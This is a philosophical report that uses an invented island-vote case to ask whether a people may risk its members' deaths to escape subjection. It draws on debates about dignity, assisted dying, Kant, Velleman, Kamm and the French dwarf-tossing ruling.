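# Human dignity and choosing death over a degraded life: may a democracy accept catastrophic risk for its own members?

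## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Many people hold that a competent adult may refuse to go on living in a condition she finds degrading. Peoples have made the same claim about themselves, usually in wartime, when they have said it is better to die free than to live under a master. The philosophical question is whether the collective claim follows from the individual one. May a people that decides fairly and with good information choose a course that could kill its own members, in order to escape a life it regards as degraded? This question came up repeatedly in Cold War arguments over nuclear deterrence, and it bears on how much risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence a society may accept.

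In this report, a degraded life is one that lacks something the person living it considers essential to living as a person, such as reason, independence or freedom from a master. Defenders and opponents of choosing death over such a life both appeal to dignity. Some mean a worth that every person has, while others mean each person's standing to decide how to live and die.

Communities have faced this choice since ancient times. In 416 BC Athens told the small island of Melos to become a tributary or face war. Melian officials kept the Athenian envoys away from the popular assembly and rejected the offer themselves. After a siege, the Athenians killed the grown men they captured and sold the women and children as slaves. Because a few officials decided for everyone, Melos is a poor test of what a people may do. An invented case can avoid this problem by having the people decide.

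### The island vote

An island has 1,000 inhabitants, 751 of them adults. An outside power offers to rule it permanently. Everybody would eat, the clinics would stay open and the garrison would kill nobody, but the islanders would never again make their own laws. If they resist instead, they have a 70 percent chance of staying free and a 30 percent chance that everyone on the island dies, including the 249 children. There is no outcome in between and nowhere to flee. All 751 adults vote to resist.

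If the islanders accepted the offer, they would lose their collective self-determination, meaning a people's government of itself through its own institutions, free of outside control. In *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (1996) distinguishes several ideas within that phrase (a state of one's own, control over the group's essential affairs, democratic participation) and takes internal control to be the core. He points out that Czechs and Poles had their own states during the Cold War, yet the Soviet Union dominated both. The outside power could likewise let the islanders keep a flag and an elected council but end their self-determination by keeping final authority for itself. The islanders would then live under domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if the other never uses it. Because the offer involves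 no hunger or cruelty, domination is the only thing in it they could object to.

The 30 percent chance is a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of an outcome that kills all or most members of a society, or of humanity. Whether people would die together matters as well as the size of the risk. Suppose resistance instead gave each islander an independent 30 percent chance of dying. Each person would run the same risk, and the expected number of deaths would still be 300. But roughly 700 people would almost certainly survive, and the probability of losing all 1,000 would be 0.3 to the power of 1,000, a decimal point followed by 522 zeros before the first nonzero digit. In the island vote, either everyone dies or no one does, and adding up a thousand individual risks leaves out that difference.

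### Three questions inside "may they?"

"May the islanders resist?" can mean "Is it wrong for them to resist?", "May outsiders stop them?", or "Does the vote make the risk acceptable for each person exposed to it?" The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) developed terms that distinguish these questions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* explains them.

A permission to do something is the absence of a duty not to do it. Hohfeld called this a "privilege". In the encyclopedia's example, you may pick up a shell on a beach because you have no duty to leave it there. But that permission alone does not oblige others to let you have the shell, and another walker who picks it up first does you no wrong. Likewise, even if it is not wrong for the islanders to resist, it does not follow that everyone else must let them.

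For that they need a claim against interference, meaning a right that others not stop them. A third country's navy might, for example, be able to disarm the island overnight without bloodshed, leaving the islanders no choice but to accept foreign rule. If they have a claim, the third country owes it to them not to do this. It may owe them this even if resisting is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that a person who asserts a right to do something is telling others that they have a duty not to interfere, without denying that the act is wrong. *Defending the Right to Do Wrong* describes this as a right against the enforcement of one's own duties. It bases the right mainly on personal autonomy, since a person who can never choose wrongly has little part in forming her own moral character. It concedes that some objections reduce how often,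 and how strongly, autonomy supports such rights.

A power to authorise is the ability to make an act that would otherwise wrong you permissible by consenting to it. A neighbour who invites you in uses this power to release you from your duty to stay off the property. Consent of this kind works person by person. When an islander agrees to run the 30 percent risk, the others no longer wrong her by exposing her to it, but her agreement doesn't change what they owe anyone else. This is why the base case starts with a unanimous vote. All 751 adults have agreed, so the question of whether a majority can consent for a dissenter does not yet arise, but the 249 children have not given their consent.

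There may also be things to which nobody can effectively consent. Simmons (1998) notes in *Forms and conditions* that courts in most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave or to let oneself be killed. He mentions two possible moral grounds: the rights in question may be inalienable, or creating a moral obligation to do something immoral may be a contradiction. But the legal rule is limited evidence, because a court can refuse to hold you to such an agreement without deciding whether someone who killed you at your request would have wronged you.

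A single smoker is enough to show that the three answers can differ. Velleman (1999), in *A Right of Self-Termination?*, recalls a fellow philosopher who waved a cigarette while defending his right to live and die smoking rather than quit and merely survive. Velleman was just beginning a year of chemotherapy. He came to think that smoking for that reason is wrong, because it treats a person as something to trade for pleasures. Yet he adds: "I don't go around snatching cigarettes out of people's mouths." One person's wrongdoing does not automatically license another to step in. The tobacco company gets no such latitude, because on his view helping someone to do wrong is itself wrong, however willing the customer. So the smoker lacks a permission, bystanders may still have to leave him alone, and his willingness to buy does not clear the seller. (Velleman stops short of granting the smoker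 a claim. A bystander might have to hold back for reasons that have nothing to do with what anyone owes the smoker.)

A patient who refuses treatment has a stronger claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, it is impermissible to intervene substantially on a competent adult without her informed and voluntary consent, even when the intervention would help her, unless third parties are in severe jeopardy. Her claim against being treated does not depend on her refusal being wise. But it does not give her the power to authorise the doctor to kill her, which needs a separate argument.

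A similar gap exists for states. Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, argues that a government can be illegitimate towards its own citizens while foreigners must still act as if it were legitimate and keep their armies out. He allows exceptions, including massacre, enslavement and mass expulsion. On this view, the third country might have to keep its navy in port even if the islanders were wrong to resist. But Walzer's argument depends heavily on how little foreigners know about another community's history and loyalties, and a foreigner can know quite well that there is a 30 percent chance that everyone dies.

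### Whose choice, and for whose good

Much of the case for leaving people alone concerns self-regarding choices, those whose serious effects fall only on the people who make them. Mill (1859) gives the classic statement in *On Liberty*, arguing that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. His principle also protects conduct that affects others "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation", and it allows adults to join together for any purpose that harms nobody else. It does not cover children, because Mill thought that others must protect them even from their own actions.

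The definition includes the word "serious" because almost every death affects other people. Velleman remarks that a tumour rarely affects fewer people than an extended family. Mill saw this difficulty and limited his sphere of liberty to conduct that affects others, if at all, only indirectly, through what happens to the person who acts.

Paternalism is interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) gives three conditions: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and whoever interferes does so only because they believe it will promote that person's welfare, interests or values. Whether the third country acts paternalistically in disarming the islanders therefore depends on its motive. It does if it disarms them solely so that they will live, but not if it does so to keep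 the fighting off its own coast. If its aim is to save the children from a decision the adults have made, it does not act paternalistically towards the adults.

Soft and hard paternalists would give that navy different orders. The standard illustration is Mill's case of a man about to step onto a damaged bridge, with no time to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even if he knows. At the island, the soft paternalist lifts the blockade after checking that the voters understand the 30 percent figure, while the hard paternalist may keep it in place. Mill would have allowed despotism over what he called "backward states of society", provided it improved them. An outside power might invoke that exception, but Mill says it lapses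 once people can improve through free and equal discussion.

The islanders can do that by stipulation, because they vote in an idealised democracy, meaning an imagined one whose members are equal, well informed and unmanipulated, and have deliberated fully before voting. Democracy as such requires less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines it as collective decision-making with a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage, which may mean only one person, one vote. Because the islanders' vote is idealised, an objection to resistance cannot rest on fraud, panic or propaganda.

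It does not make the result binding. The same encyclopedia entry separates reasons for preferring democracy to other ways of deciding from reasons for obeying its decisions. An islander could think the vote was the best available procedure and still deny that she had a duty to comply with the outcome.

### Choosing death, risking it, and letting a people end

A patient who takes a lethal dose chooses death as her means of escape, whereas the islanders choose a risk of death, and their plan fails if they all die. Velleman draws the same distinction between most cases of assisted suicide, where the patient shortens her life to make it better as a whole, and smoking, where an early death is a likely consequence of something the smoker enjoys. He still does not excuse the smoker, because he objects to trading one's life for a benefit, and a person can do that by risking death as well as by choosing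 it. Whether the islanders do so depends on whether freedom from a master is just another benefit, like the pleasure of a cigarette.

A people can also end without anyone killing its members. Suppose the islanders accept foreign rule, and over the next century some emigrate, others marry into the ruling nation, and many have no children. Eventually nobody is left who thinks of herself as an islander. Something perhaps of great value has been lost, but every islander lived out her life. On Velleman's account, the value of persons requires us to respect the people who exist, not to maximise their number. An objection to killing 1,000 people is therefore not automatically an objection to their descendants fading away as a people. And a right to let a people fade away would not by itself include a right to expose its living members to death. Phrases such as "the end of the island" can refer to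 either the killing or the fading away, so an argument that uses them can switch between the two meanings.

### The argument from the individual to the people

The case for the islanders' right to resist can now be set out in four steps:

1. A person may choose death over a degraded life.
2. A people stands to its members as a person stands to herself.
3. An ideal democratic vote is the people's choice.
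4. So a people may, by such a vote, choose a course that risks its members' deaths in order to escape a degraded life.

The word "may" has to keep the same meaning throughout the argument. If step 1 is true only in the sense that nobody may force treatment on a dying patient, it can support at most a claim against the third country's navy. It would not give the voters the power to authorise the risk on behalf of anyone who had not agreed to it. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that comfortable and permanent subjection is a degraded life in the sense that step 1 needs.

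Later sections test step 1 by examining what dignity means, whether one person may choose death, and how well people predict which lives they would find degrading. The last question also bears on the unstated premise.

The argument depends most on step 2, which compares a people to a person. Mill warned that so-called self-government is really the government "of each by all the rest". McMahan says that treating whatever a state does inside its borders as self-regarding takes "the fiction of a collective self too literally". Three sections examine the comparison. The first covers a people's right to make a disastrous choice, a right Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought no outsider could deny them. The second covers adults who vote against the risk. The third covers children, future people and outsiders, and includes Hans Jonas's rule against gambling with humanity's existence. The section on idealised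 democracy examines step 3. The sections on the Cold War and on AI apply the whole argument to cases where the stakes are larger than one island and nobody can reliably quantify the risk.

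## What human dignity means, and why both sides appeal to it

Campaigners for assisted dying ask for "death with dignity". The Catholic Church cites the dignity of every human being when it condemns euthanasia. The two sides mean different things by the word. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) declares all human beings "free and equal in dignity and rights", but its drafters disagreed about what dignity meant, as *Three Concepts of Dignity* notes.

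Dignity has four relevant meanings: a worth beyond price, a high rank that everybody holds, a dignified bearing, and self-rule. A person can lose or give up her dignity in some of these senses but not in others, so the islanders need to know which kind of dignity they would be dying for.

### Worth beyond price

The best-known account of dignity as worth comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who wrote that everything has "either a price or a dignity". A thing with a price can be exchanged for something else, but a thing with dignity has no equivalent. As Cholbi explains in *Dignity and Assisted Dying* (2017), Kant gives this standing to rational agency, meaning a person's capacity to choose her own ends and act on principles. People have it equally, whatever their social rank.

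People don't lose this worth by behaving badly or being treated badly. Kant thought that even a condemned murderer keeps enough of it to make torturing him wrong. On Cholbi's reading, people lose it only when they lose rational agency for good, as in a permanent vegetative state.

People cannot waive their own dignity either. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant considers an old legal maxim that a willing person suffers no injustice, which seems to imply that you cannot wrong yourself. He replies that a person who disposes of herself for her own purposes degrades the humanity in her. He had already applied this idea in *Grounding for the Metaphysics of Morals* to a man who kills himself to escape hardship, and who thereby uses his own person merely as a means to a tolerable condition. (Velleman's objection to the smoker has the same source.) Yet Kant did not think that others could enforce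 the duty to preserve yourself. Cholbi explains that you fulfil this duty only by making your own preservation one of your ends, and nobody can force you to adopt an end. A person therefore wrongs herself by trading her life for relief, but that wrong does not justify others in coercing her.

This ban on suicide does not apply to the islanders' resistance. In his lectures on ethics, Kant says that "it is no suicide to risk one's life against one's enemies", because a fighter, unlike a suicide, does not intend to destroy himself. He adds that someone who can stay alive only by dishonouring her humanity ought to give up her life. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he raises a case that could describe the island's offer. A master takes a serf's freedom and then looks after him according to the master's own idea of happiness. Kant asks whether surrendering yourself to such a man, counting on his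 kindness, would not be "the greatest throwing away of one's humanity".

But the lectures also discuss Cato, the Roman politician who killed himself rather than fall into Julius Caesar's hands. Kant thinks it would have been nobler for Cato to endure whatever Caesar did to him. He seems to think a person can be in a tyrant's power without dishonour, as long as he does nothing dishonourable himself. An islander who obeyed the garrison's traffic laws and never flattered its officers might keep her dignity, in Kant's sense, for life. Whether Kant would want her to fight depends on what foreign rule would make her do.

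### Rank

Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, thinks Kant's definition applies the word "dignity" to the wrong idea. Kant's German term, *Würde*, is closer to "worth". The English word once referred to rank, so a king had one dignity and a bishop another, and Waldron argues that modern human dignity is a noble's rank extended to everybody. The distinction affects how people should respond to dignity, because they protect and treasure something of great worth but defer to a person of high rank.

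Steven Pinker, a psychologist, complained that writers on dignity contradict themselves by saying both that slavery takes dignity away and that nothing can. Waldron answers with the case of a legally free man whom someone keeps in chains by mistake. The man still has the status of a free man, and his complaint is that his captors ignore it. In the same way, mistreated people keep their dignity, understood as a rank, even when others fail to honour it.

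That answer works if the rank is moral. Waldron mentions another possibility, from the political theorist Hannah Arendt. She held that Athenian citizens made themselves equal through institutions, such as the equal right to speak in the assembly, and were not equal by nature. On this view, a conqueror who closed the assembly would also abolish the rank. Kant once wrote that everyone has at least "the dignity of a citizen", and the islanders would lose that dignity.

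People can give up some ranks but not others. Since 1963 a British hereditary peer has been able to disclaim his title for life, but his heir can still inherit it. If human rank worked like a peerage, an adult islander could renounce her own standing but not her daughter's. Waldron compares children to heirs, borrowing John Locke's remark that children are born to a state of full equality, though not in it. But the comparison with a peerage is imperfect, because a person who lets others treat her as an inferior may make life harder for people like her, while a peer who disclaims his title doesn't affect other peers.

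If dignity is a kind of rank, subjection injures people even when their rulers are kind. Outsiders also have some reason to defer to an adult's decision about her own death. But most nobles who lost their titles went on living, and this view of dignity doesn't imply that death is better than losing rank.

### Bearing and self-rule

A person with a dignified bearing is upright and self-possessed, even when things go badly. This is one natural reading of "death with dignity", which Cholbi explains as dying without overwhelming pain and with one's faculties intact. Illness or torture can destroy such a bearing within days, and people can also set it aside by choice, as clowns do. A patient who wants to die before she loses it has an understandable reason, but so does a patient who thinks it more dignified to endure to the end. We cannot decide between them by appealing to admiration for a dignified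 bearing, nor can we decide that way between an islander who fights and one who stays calm under occupation.

Supporters of assisted dying rely most on dignity in the sense of self-rule. In the 1997 "Philosophers' Brief", which Cholbi quotes, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and others argued that people have a right to make choices "central to personal dignity and autonomy", including some control over when and how they die. The philosopher James Griffin bases his theory of human rights on a similar idea, the capacity to decide what to make of one's life.

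Dementia can take this capacity away, and a jailer can stop you from using it. People often waive parts of it. A patient who tells her surgeon to decide for her is still ruling herself when she does so. Giving up all of it is more puzzling, because someone who sold herself into slavery would use her self-rule to end it, and so does someone who chooses to die. A defender of assisted dying can reply that the cases differ because the slave goes on living under another person's direction, while the dead patient does not. The islanders could make the same argument for choosing death over subjection.

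Dworkin's account of dignity shows why both sides appeal to it. Waldron reports that Dworkin defined dignity by two principles: every human life has objective value, and each person has a special responsibility for how her own life goes. Someone deciding whether to die may find that the first principle is a reason to live and the second is a reason for everyone else to leave the decision to her.

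### Empowerment, constraint and the dwarf-throwing case

The legal theorists Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword distinguish two ways of appealing to dignity. In dignity as empowerment, dignity is the basis of a person's rights, including the right to choose, and she may waive its protection. In dignity as constraint, dignity limits what anyone may do, whether or not she consents. Dignity understood as self-rule mostly empowers people. Dignity understood as worth, in Kant's sense, both empowers and constrains them, because it forbids people to use others or themselves.

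The two came into conflict over a nightclub act near Paris. In July 1991, Manuel Wackenheim, who has dwarfism, began performing in "dwarf tossing" shows, in which he wore padding and let customers throw him onto an air bed. He had been lonely and out of work, and the act paid him 20,000 francs a month, about 3,000 euros. That October, the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge banned a show at a local discotheque. Wackenheim and his employer challenged the ban in court in Versailles and won. The judges held that even if the show was degrading, the mayor needed a particular local reason to ban it. A court in Marseille, ruling on a similar ban in Aix-en-Provence, did not think the show violated dignity at all.

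France's highest administrative court overturned both judgments in October 1995. In *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge*, the Conseil d’État (1995) held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, which mayors have the power to protect. The court considered the show an affront to dignity by its very purpose, because it used a disabled person as a projectile and presented him as disabled. The mayor could ban it even though Wackenheim had agreed freely, for pay and with safety equipment. Thirty years later, the town of Morsang-sur-Orge (2025) scheduled six days of talks on dignity and, in its programme, credited the judgment as the first to make dignity part of public order.

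Frydman (1995), the independent adviser who recommended this result to the court, made several quite different arguments in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine*. He called dignity an absolute concept that cannot be adjusted to each person's own view of it, and compared Wackenheim to an assault victim, whose consent does not excuse the attacker. He also held that dignity was not for sale, so the wages made matters worse. These three arguments treat dignity as a constraint. His next argument was paternalist: the law already protects people from themselves by requiring seat belts and motorcycle helmets. Finally, he said that siding with Wackenheim would put one man's advantage above the need to prevent "the humiliation of an entire community".

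If that last point is right, Wackenheim's choice was not self-regarding, and even someone who rejects paternalism could support the ban. Frydman cited protests by the national association of people of small stature and by Mimie Mathy, a well-known actress with dwarfism. The protests show that other people felt humiliated, but not that anyone treated them worse because of the shows, which a follower of Mill would want to know. Frydman also admitted that ideas of indignity change. The same court had let a mayor ban a boxing match in 1924, and he thought the French of a century earlier were more shocked by erotic shows than by the display of "freaks".

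Wackenheim then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He said that France had no other work for dwarfs, that his employer had given up the shows, and that "dignity consists in having a job". In *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), the Committee examined only his claim of discrimination. It dismissed his other claims, including one about his right to a private life, which he had never raised in the French courts. It rejected the discrimination claim, reasoning that the ban applied only to dwarfs because only dwarfs could be thrown, and that the ban was necessary to protect public order, which includes considerations of dignity.

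The explanation is thin, since Frydman had argued that audiences came to see a disability, not just someone light enough to throw. The Committee also did not decide whether a person can waive his own dignity, so its decision gives limited support to defenders of constraint. *“Dwarf Tossing”, Human Dignity and Individual Agency*, in the journal *Inter Gentes*, reads the case as a conflict between dignity and individual agency. But Wackenheim also appealed to dignity, which he said he found in earning a wage and belonging to a troupe of performers.

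In the terms used for the island, the French court denied Wackenheim a claim against interference and, at least in a public show, the power to authorise customers to throw him. It did not find that he had committed an offence, and Frydman noted that no criminal law covered the shows.

Suppose the islanders treated dignity the same way. An islander who wanted to accept foreign rule in return for food and clinics would be trading away something that nobody may trade, and her neighbours might claim a right to stop her. But an opponent of resistance could say that nobody may trade away life either, and conclude that the islanders may not risk their lives for freedom. Dignity as constraint therefore threatens to rule out both of the island's options, unless its defenders say what nobody may trade. Dignity as empowerment rules out neither option for a consenting adult, but it does not explain the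 children's position.

### Is the concept useless?

In 2003 the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in the *British Medical Journal* that medical ethics could do without the concept of dignity. She said that when the word has a clear meaning, it means respect for persons or their autonomy, which requires things like informed consent, confidentiality and protection from abuse. She considered any use beyond that a slogan. On her view, patients who ask for death with dignity could just as well ask doctors to respect their wishes.

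Waldron replies that Macklin and Pinker attack the word "dignity" because they dislike the Catholic positions that people use it to defend. He may be right about their motive, but their criticism could still be correct, and there are better replies to it.

The dwarf-throwing case is one counterexample to Macklin's claim that dignity is a redundant concept. The court used dignity to override what Wackenheim had freely chosen, so it cannot have meant respect for his autonomy. Macklin could answer that she objects to exactly such uses. But then the concept isn't redundant, and she has to show that the argument behind those uses is wrong.

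Another reply is that people can be degraded even when they have little autonomy to respect. A prisoner has lawfully lost most of his freedom, but the ban on degrading treatment still requires his guards to leave him, as Waldron puts it, "a modicum of self-control and self-possession". A newborn baby or a person with advanced dementia can also be degraded, though neither has any considered wishes to override. Macklin's "respect for persons" could cover these cases only if it means more than respect for autonomy.

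The Kantian reply is the most ambitious, because it says that autonomy depends on worth. Cholbi sets it out as a regress:

1. You have wide discretion over your own welfare, and some value must explain why others should respect it.
2. If you had the same discretion over that value, so that you could discard it at will, a further value would have to explain why others should respect that.
3. The series has to stop at a value over which you have no such discretion.
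4. For Kant it stops at your rational agency, which you must therefore honour and not merely use.

Even if the regress must stop somewhere, it does not follow that honouring rational agency always means keeping it in existence. Klampfer's *Suicide, Euthanasia and Human Dignity* (2001) similarly argues that you can care about a person for her own sake and still welcome her death if life is no longer good for her. The regress argument gives Macklin a reason to think that worth and autonomy are different things, but it does not prove that worth forbids choosing death.

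Her complaint about slogans has held up better, and it has recently been extended to the regulation of artificial intelligence. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (Rueda, Ausín and colleagues, 2025) counts six uses of the word in the European Union's AI Act, which presents dignity as both a value and a right but never defines it. A United Nations report on governing AI links dignity to risks as different as nudging, surveillance and the selection of military targets. Writers have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly. The paper also finds a problem in the claim that AI threatens human dignity. If dignity is an inviolable worth, no machine can reduce it, and the claim can mean at most that someone treats people as if they lacked it. If dignity is a status, people can lose it, but the critic has to say which status and how. The paper recommends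 naming the concrete concern, such as discrimination or loss of autonomy, wherever possible.

### The dignity of a people and the dignity of humanity

When Frydman wrote of a humiliated community, he moved from one man's dignity to that of a group. *Against Group Dignity* (2022) traces a similar shift in international law. The Universal Declaration and the two human rights covenants of 1966 refer to the dignity of the human person, while more recent human rights instruments also attribute dignity to groups. The islanders might likewise say they are fighting for the dignity of the island.

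"The dignity of the island" may only be short for the dignity of its 1,000 people. In that case each adult can risk her own life to protect her own standing, and every adult has agreed to the risk, because the vote was unanimous. But the island then has no separate honour to weigh against the lives of the 249 children, whose dignity is already part of the island's.

Groups may have something more than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, some theorists treat a group as a moral entity in its own right, while others think its members hold its rights jointly. The second view suits self-government, because nobody can hold an election alone. If the islanders jointly hold a dignity of this kind, an outside power that takes it wrongs them all together. They would have a joint claim against that power, and perhaps against a third country that disarmed them.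 But a good that exists for the sake of its holders is a poor reason to risk all their lives, and the children are among those holders.

The boldest view is that the island has a dignity of its own. *Taking Group Rights Carefully* describes a related idea as logically possible, that a community has interests of its own weighty enough to impose duties on others. How the islanders could use such a dignity depends on which sense of the word they mean.

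The island's dignity is easy to understand as rank. Governments treat one another as formal equals, and a tributary ranks below an independent state. Foreign rule would lower the island's rank, and by stipulation the loss would be permanent. This shows that subjection would be a loss, but not how many lives the islanders may risk to prevent it.

If dignity means self-rule, the island's dignity would be its collective self-determination. That might give the island a claim against outsiders. But it would give the adults authority over the children's lives only if a people's relation to its members is like a person's relation to herself. That is the disputed second step of the main argument.

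Worth beyond price would seem to be the most powerful thing a people could have, but it permits surprisingly little. On Cholbi's account of Kant, you may not exchange what has dignity for anything with a price, or even for something else that has dignity. An island of priceless worth still could not buy its survival as a free people with the life of one child. (Exposing a child to a 30 percent risk may not be an exchange of that sort, and the islanders would have to argue that it isn't.)

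The phrase "the dignity of humanity" invites a further confusion. Kant wrote about the humanity in each person, meaning her rational nature, but in both English and German the word can also mean the human species. When he says that a man should sacrifice his life rather than dishonour humanity, he is telling each person what to do with her own life. Someone who concludes that mankind should risk extinction rather than live in disgrace has switched from the first meaning to the second, and is also accepting a risk to other people's lives.

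If anything, Kant's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion when the whole species is at stake. He wrote that a person who kills himself removes morality from the world "as far as he can". One suicide removes little of it, because other moral beings remain. Billions would remain even if every islander died, but none would remain if all human beings died.

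## May one person choose death over a degraded life?

The islanders' argument starts from the claim that a person may choose death over a degraded life. Philosophers and courts have debated this claim mainly by asking whether a competent adult who is dying or gravely ill may have a doctor's help to die sooner. Some writers grant such a person only one or two of these: a permission to choose death, a claim against state interference, and a power to authorise a doctor's help.

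### The Philosophers' Brief

In December 1996 six American philosophers who disagreed about much else filed a joint brief with the US Supreme Court. Lower courts had ruled against bans on assisted suicide in Washington and New York, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether the bans could stand. Dworkin, Nagel and colleagues (1996), in *The Philosopher's Brief*, did not ask the judges to say when hastening death is right. They asked them to leave that question to the person who is dying. (Their co-signatories were Robert Nozick, John Rawls, Thomas Scanlon and Judith Jarvis Thomson. The *New York Review of Books* printed the brief in March 1997.) Their argument has six steps:

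1. Some decisions shape the character of a whole life, such as those about religion, marriage, having children and death. They depend on disputed convictions about why human life has value.
2. In a free society people make these decisions by their own convictions, and a majority may not impose its convictions on them.
3. People have very different convictions about dying, and nobody can dismiss these as irrational. Some patients fight for every day. Some pray for death but do nothing to hasten it. Others think that living on, in the only way they can, would disfigure the life they have made.
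4. A competent patient may already refuse treatment that keeps her alive, and a doctor may stop the treatment so that she dies. If she wants to die, there is no morally important difference between that and helping her to die more directly.
5. Some patients may choose by mistake or under pressure. This danger justifies regulation but not a complete ban.
6. So the state may not forbid a willing doctor to help a competent, terminally ill patient whose decision is informed, stable and free.

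The conclusion gives the patient a claim against interference by the state, but no right to make any particular doctor help her. It leaves open whether she is choosing well, and it doesn't depend on her being in pain. The brief points out that some patients would feel anguish at remaining alive, helpless and heavily sedated, even if doctors could remove all their pain. This matters to the islanders because the outside power has promised not to hurt them.

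The US government's lawyer agreed that such patients had a liberty at stake, but he thought a state could reasonably decide that no set of rules would be safe enough. Dworkin and colleagues replied that patients who refuse treatment face the same dangers, and that courts manage those dangers. Nevada's supreme court, for example, required two doctors not involved in the patient's care to check that the patient was competent, understood the prognosis and the options, and was under no pressure. Dworkin and colleagues also argued that a ban may save some people from a death they would not really have wanted, but it forces many thousands of others to live on in a condition they think disfigures their lives.

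The brief explains less convincingly why the right should belong only to the dying. It suggests that a state might refuse help to people who are not terminally ill, because as a group they are likely to be grateful later, but leaves the point undecided. The first three steps of its argument don't mention illness, and a healthy person can also have deep convictions about when her life has stopped being worth living. The philosopher Felicia Ackerman concluded that help in dying must be permissible for all competent adults or for none.

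Frances Kamm supports assisted dying but criticizes the fourth step. In *A Right to Choose Death?* (Boston Review, 1997), she points out that a competent patient may refuse treatment even when it would cure her and death would be bad for her. Doctors must respect her refusal because the alternative is forcing treatment on her. A doctor who declines to help someone die can leave her alone, which often violates none of her rights. So a doctor may sometimes have to stop treatment for a patient he is not permitted to help die. If Kamm is right, the right to refuse treatment is not enough to establish a right to receive help in dying.

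In June 1997 the Supreme Court went against the brief's advice and unanimously reversed both lower courts, as Wilson Quarterly's *The Death Debate* reported.

### Death as the lesser evil

Kamm offers a different argument, which concerns what is morally permissible and not what the American constitution protects. Assuming that the patient consents, it goes as follows:

1. A doctor may relieve a dying patient's severe pain with a treatment that will also shorten her life, because death is then the lesser evil and relief the greater good.
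2. A doctor may deliberately cause other lesser evils for a patient's greater good. A surgeon may remove a healthy leg in order to reach a tumour.
3. So when death is the lesser evil, a doctor may sometimes aim at it in order to end the pain.

People who accept Kamm's first step but reject her conclusion usually say that intending a death is worse than foreseeing one. Kamm replies in her second step that doctors routinely intend evils for their patients' good, so her opponents have to explain why death is different from the loss of a leg.

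Kamm also explains how a patient's consent could authorise a doctor to end her life. Kamm holds that the right to life protects a person's option to live or die. A patient who waives this right releases her doctor from his duty not to kill her, as far as that duty comes from the right. But he also has a duty not to harm her, which may remain even if she asks for the harm. Her consent is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because death must also in fact be the lesser evil for her. The brief is more permissive, because it leaves the patient to judge by her own convictions whether her life is worth continuing.

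Kamm thinks the case for helping a patient die is strongest when the reason is physical pain. For other reasons, her test is whether we would treat the problem with something that we knew would quickly kthe patient as a side effect. If we would not, we may not aim at her death to solve it. For example, we would not let a patient take a deadly drug in place of a safe one to save money, so we may not help her die to spare her family the bills.

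The islanders' resistance resembles Kamm's first step more than her third because they would risk death without aiming at it. Kamm's approach would require each adult to show that life under the garrison is bad enough to justify a 30 percent risk of death, not just to believe it sincerely.

### Velleman's reply

Velleman thinks the right asserted in the brief, to live and die by one's own convictions, rests on two principles. The first is that a person has the right to shorten her life to make it better for her on the whole. The second is that others should presume that she is right about her own good.

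He rejects the first principle but accepts the second. A person is usually the best judge of whether her life is worth living, and her likes and dislikes partly determine what is good for her. Letting people run their own lives also means letting them make mistakes, perhaps even in choosing to die.

His argument starts from what it means for something to be good for a person. He follows the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who says that a person's good is whatever it would be rational to want for her sake, out of concern for her. People who have done something shameful sometimes come to hate themselves and stop caring how their lives go. Their welfare no longer seems important because they feel worthless. "What's good for you wouldn't matter if you didn't matter," Velleman writes. From there he reasons as follows:

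1. A person's good matters only because she matters.
2. Her own value cannot be one more thing that is good for somebody, because we would then have to ask why that somebody mattered.
3. A value that depends on another cannot outweigh it, just as a means cannot matter more than the end that gives it its point.
4. So a person who ends her life solely to gain benefits or escape harms treats herself as something she could exchange for them, although they are important only because she is.

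Velleman does not think we must defer to a person's opinion of her own worth. She has that worth as one person among others, so her opinion of it carries no more weight than anyone else's. If she says she has none, she also removes the reason for respecting her choices. He compares this to selling oneself into slavery, which nobody thinks a person has the right to do just because she believes the price is fair.

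Kamm wrote that someone whose whole life is focused on unbearable pain could "decline the honor of being a person". Velleman answered that a person's worth is not an honour that she receives and could hand back. In a further exchange in 1999, Kamm objected that we may sell a work of art even though it has a value of its own. Velleman replied that the buyer can still appreciate the work, and that a better comparison would be burning a painting because you have run out of kindling.

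But burning a painting for heat benefits somebody else. A patient who wants to die to escape pain wants it for her own sake, and on Darwall's analysis that is a way of caring about her. It is not obvious why acting on this concern treats her like the painting. Velleman thinks that concern is not enough, because kindness "must be tempered with respect". He may be right, but his first three steps show only that a person's welfare cannot outweigh the person. To reach the fourth step, he also needs to show that anyone who ends a person's life for the sake of her welfare is weighing her welfare against her.

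Klampfer describes Danny Bond, a 20-year-old who decided he wanted to die on the eve of his 300th operation. During periods of relief, Bond had played sport and won a place at college. Klampfer also quotes the writer Betty Rollin's mother, who had ovarian cancer and told her daughter that she had had a wonderful life and saw no point in a slow death. Klampfer thinks a Kantian of Velleman's kind would have to tell both patients that choosing death was wrong, because their pain had not destroyed their ability to reason. But Rollin's mother does not sound like someone who thinks she is worthless.

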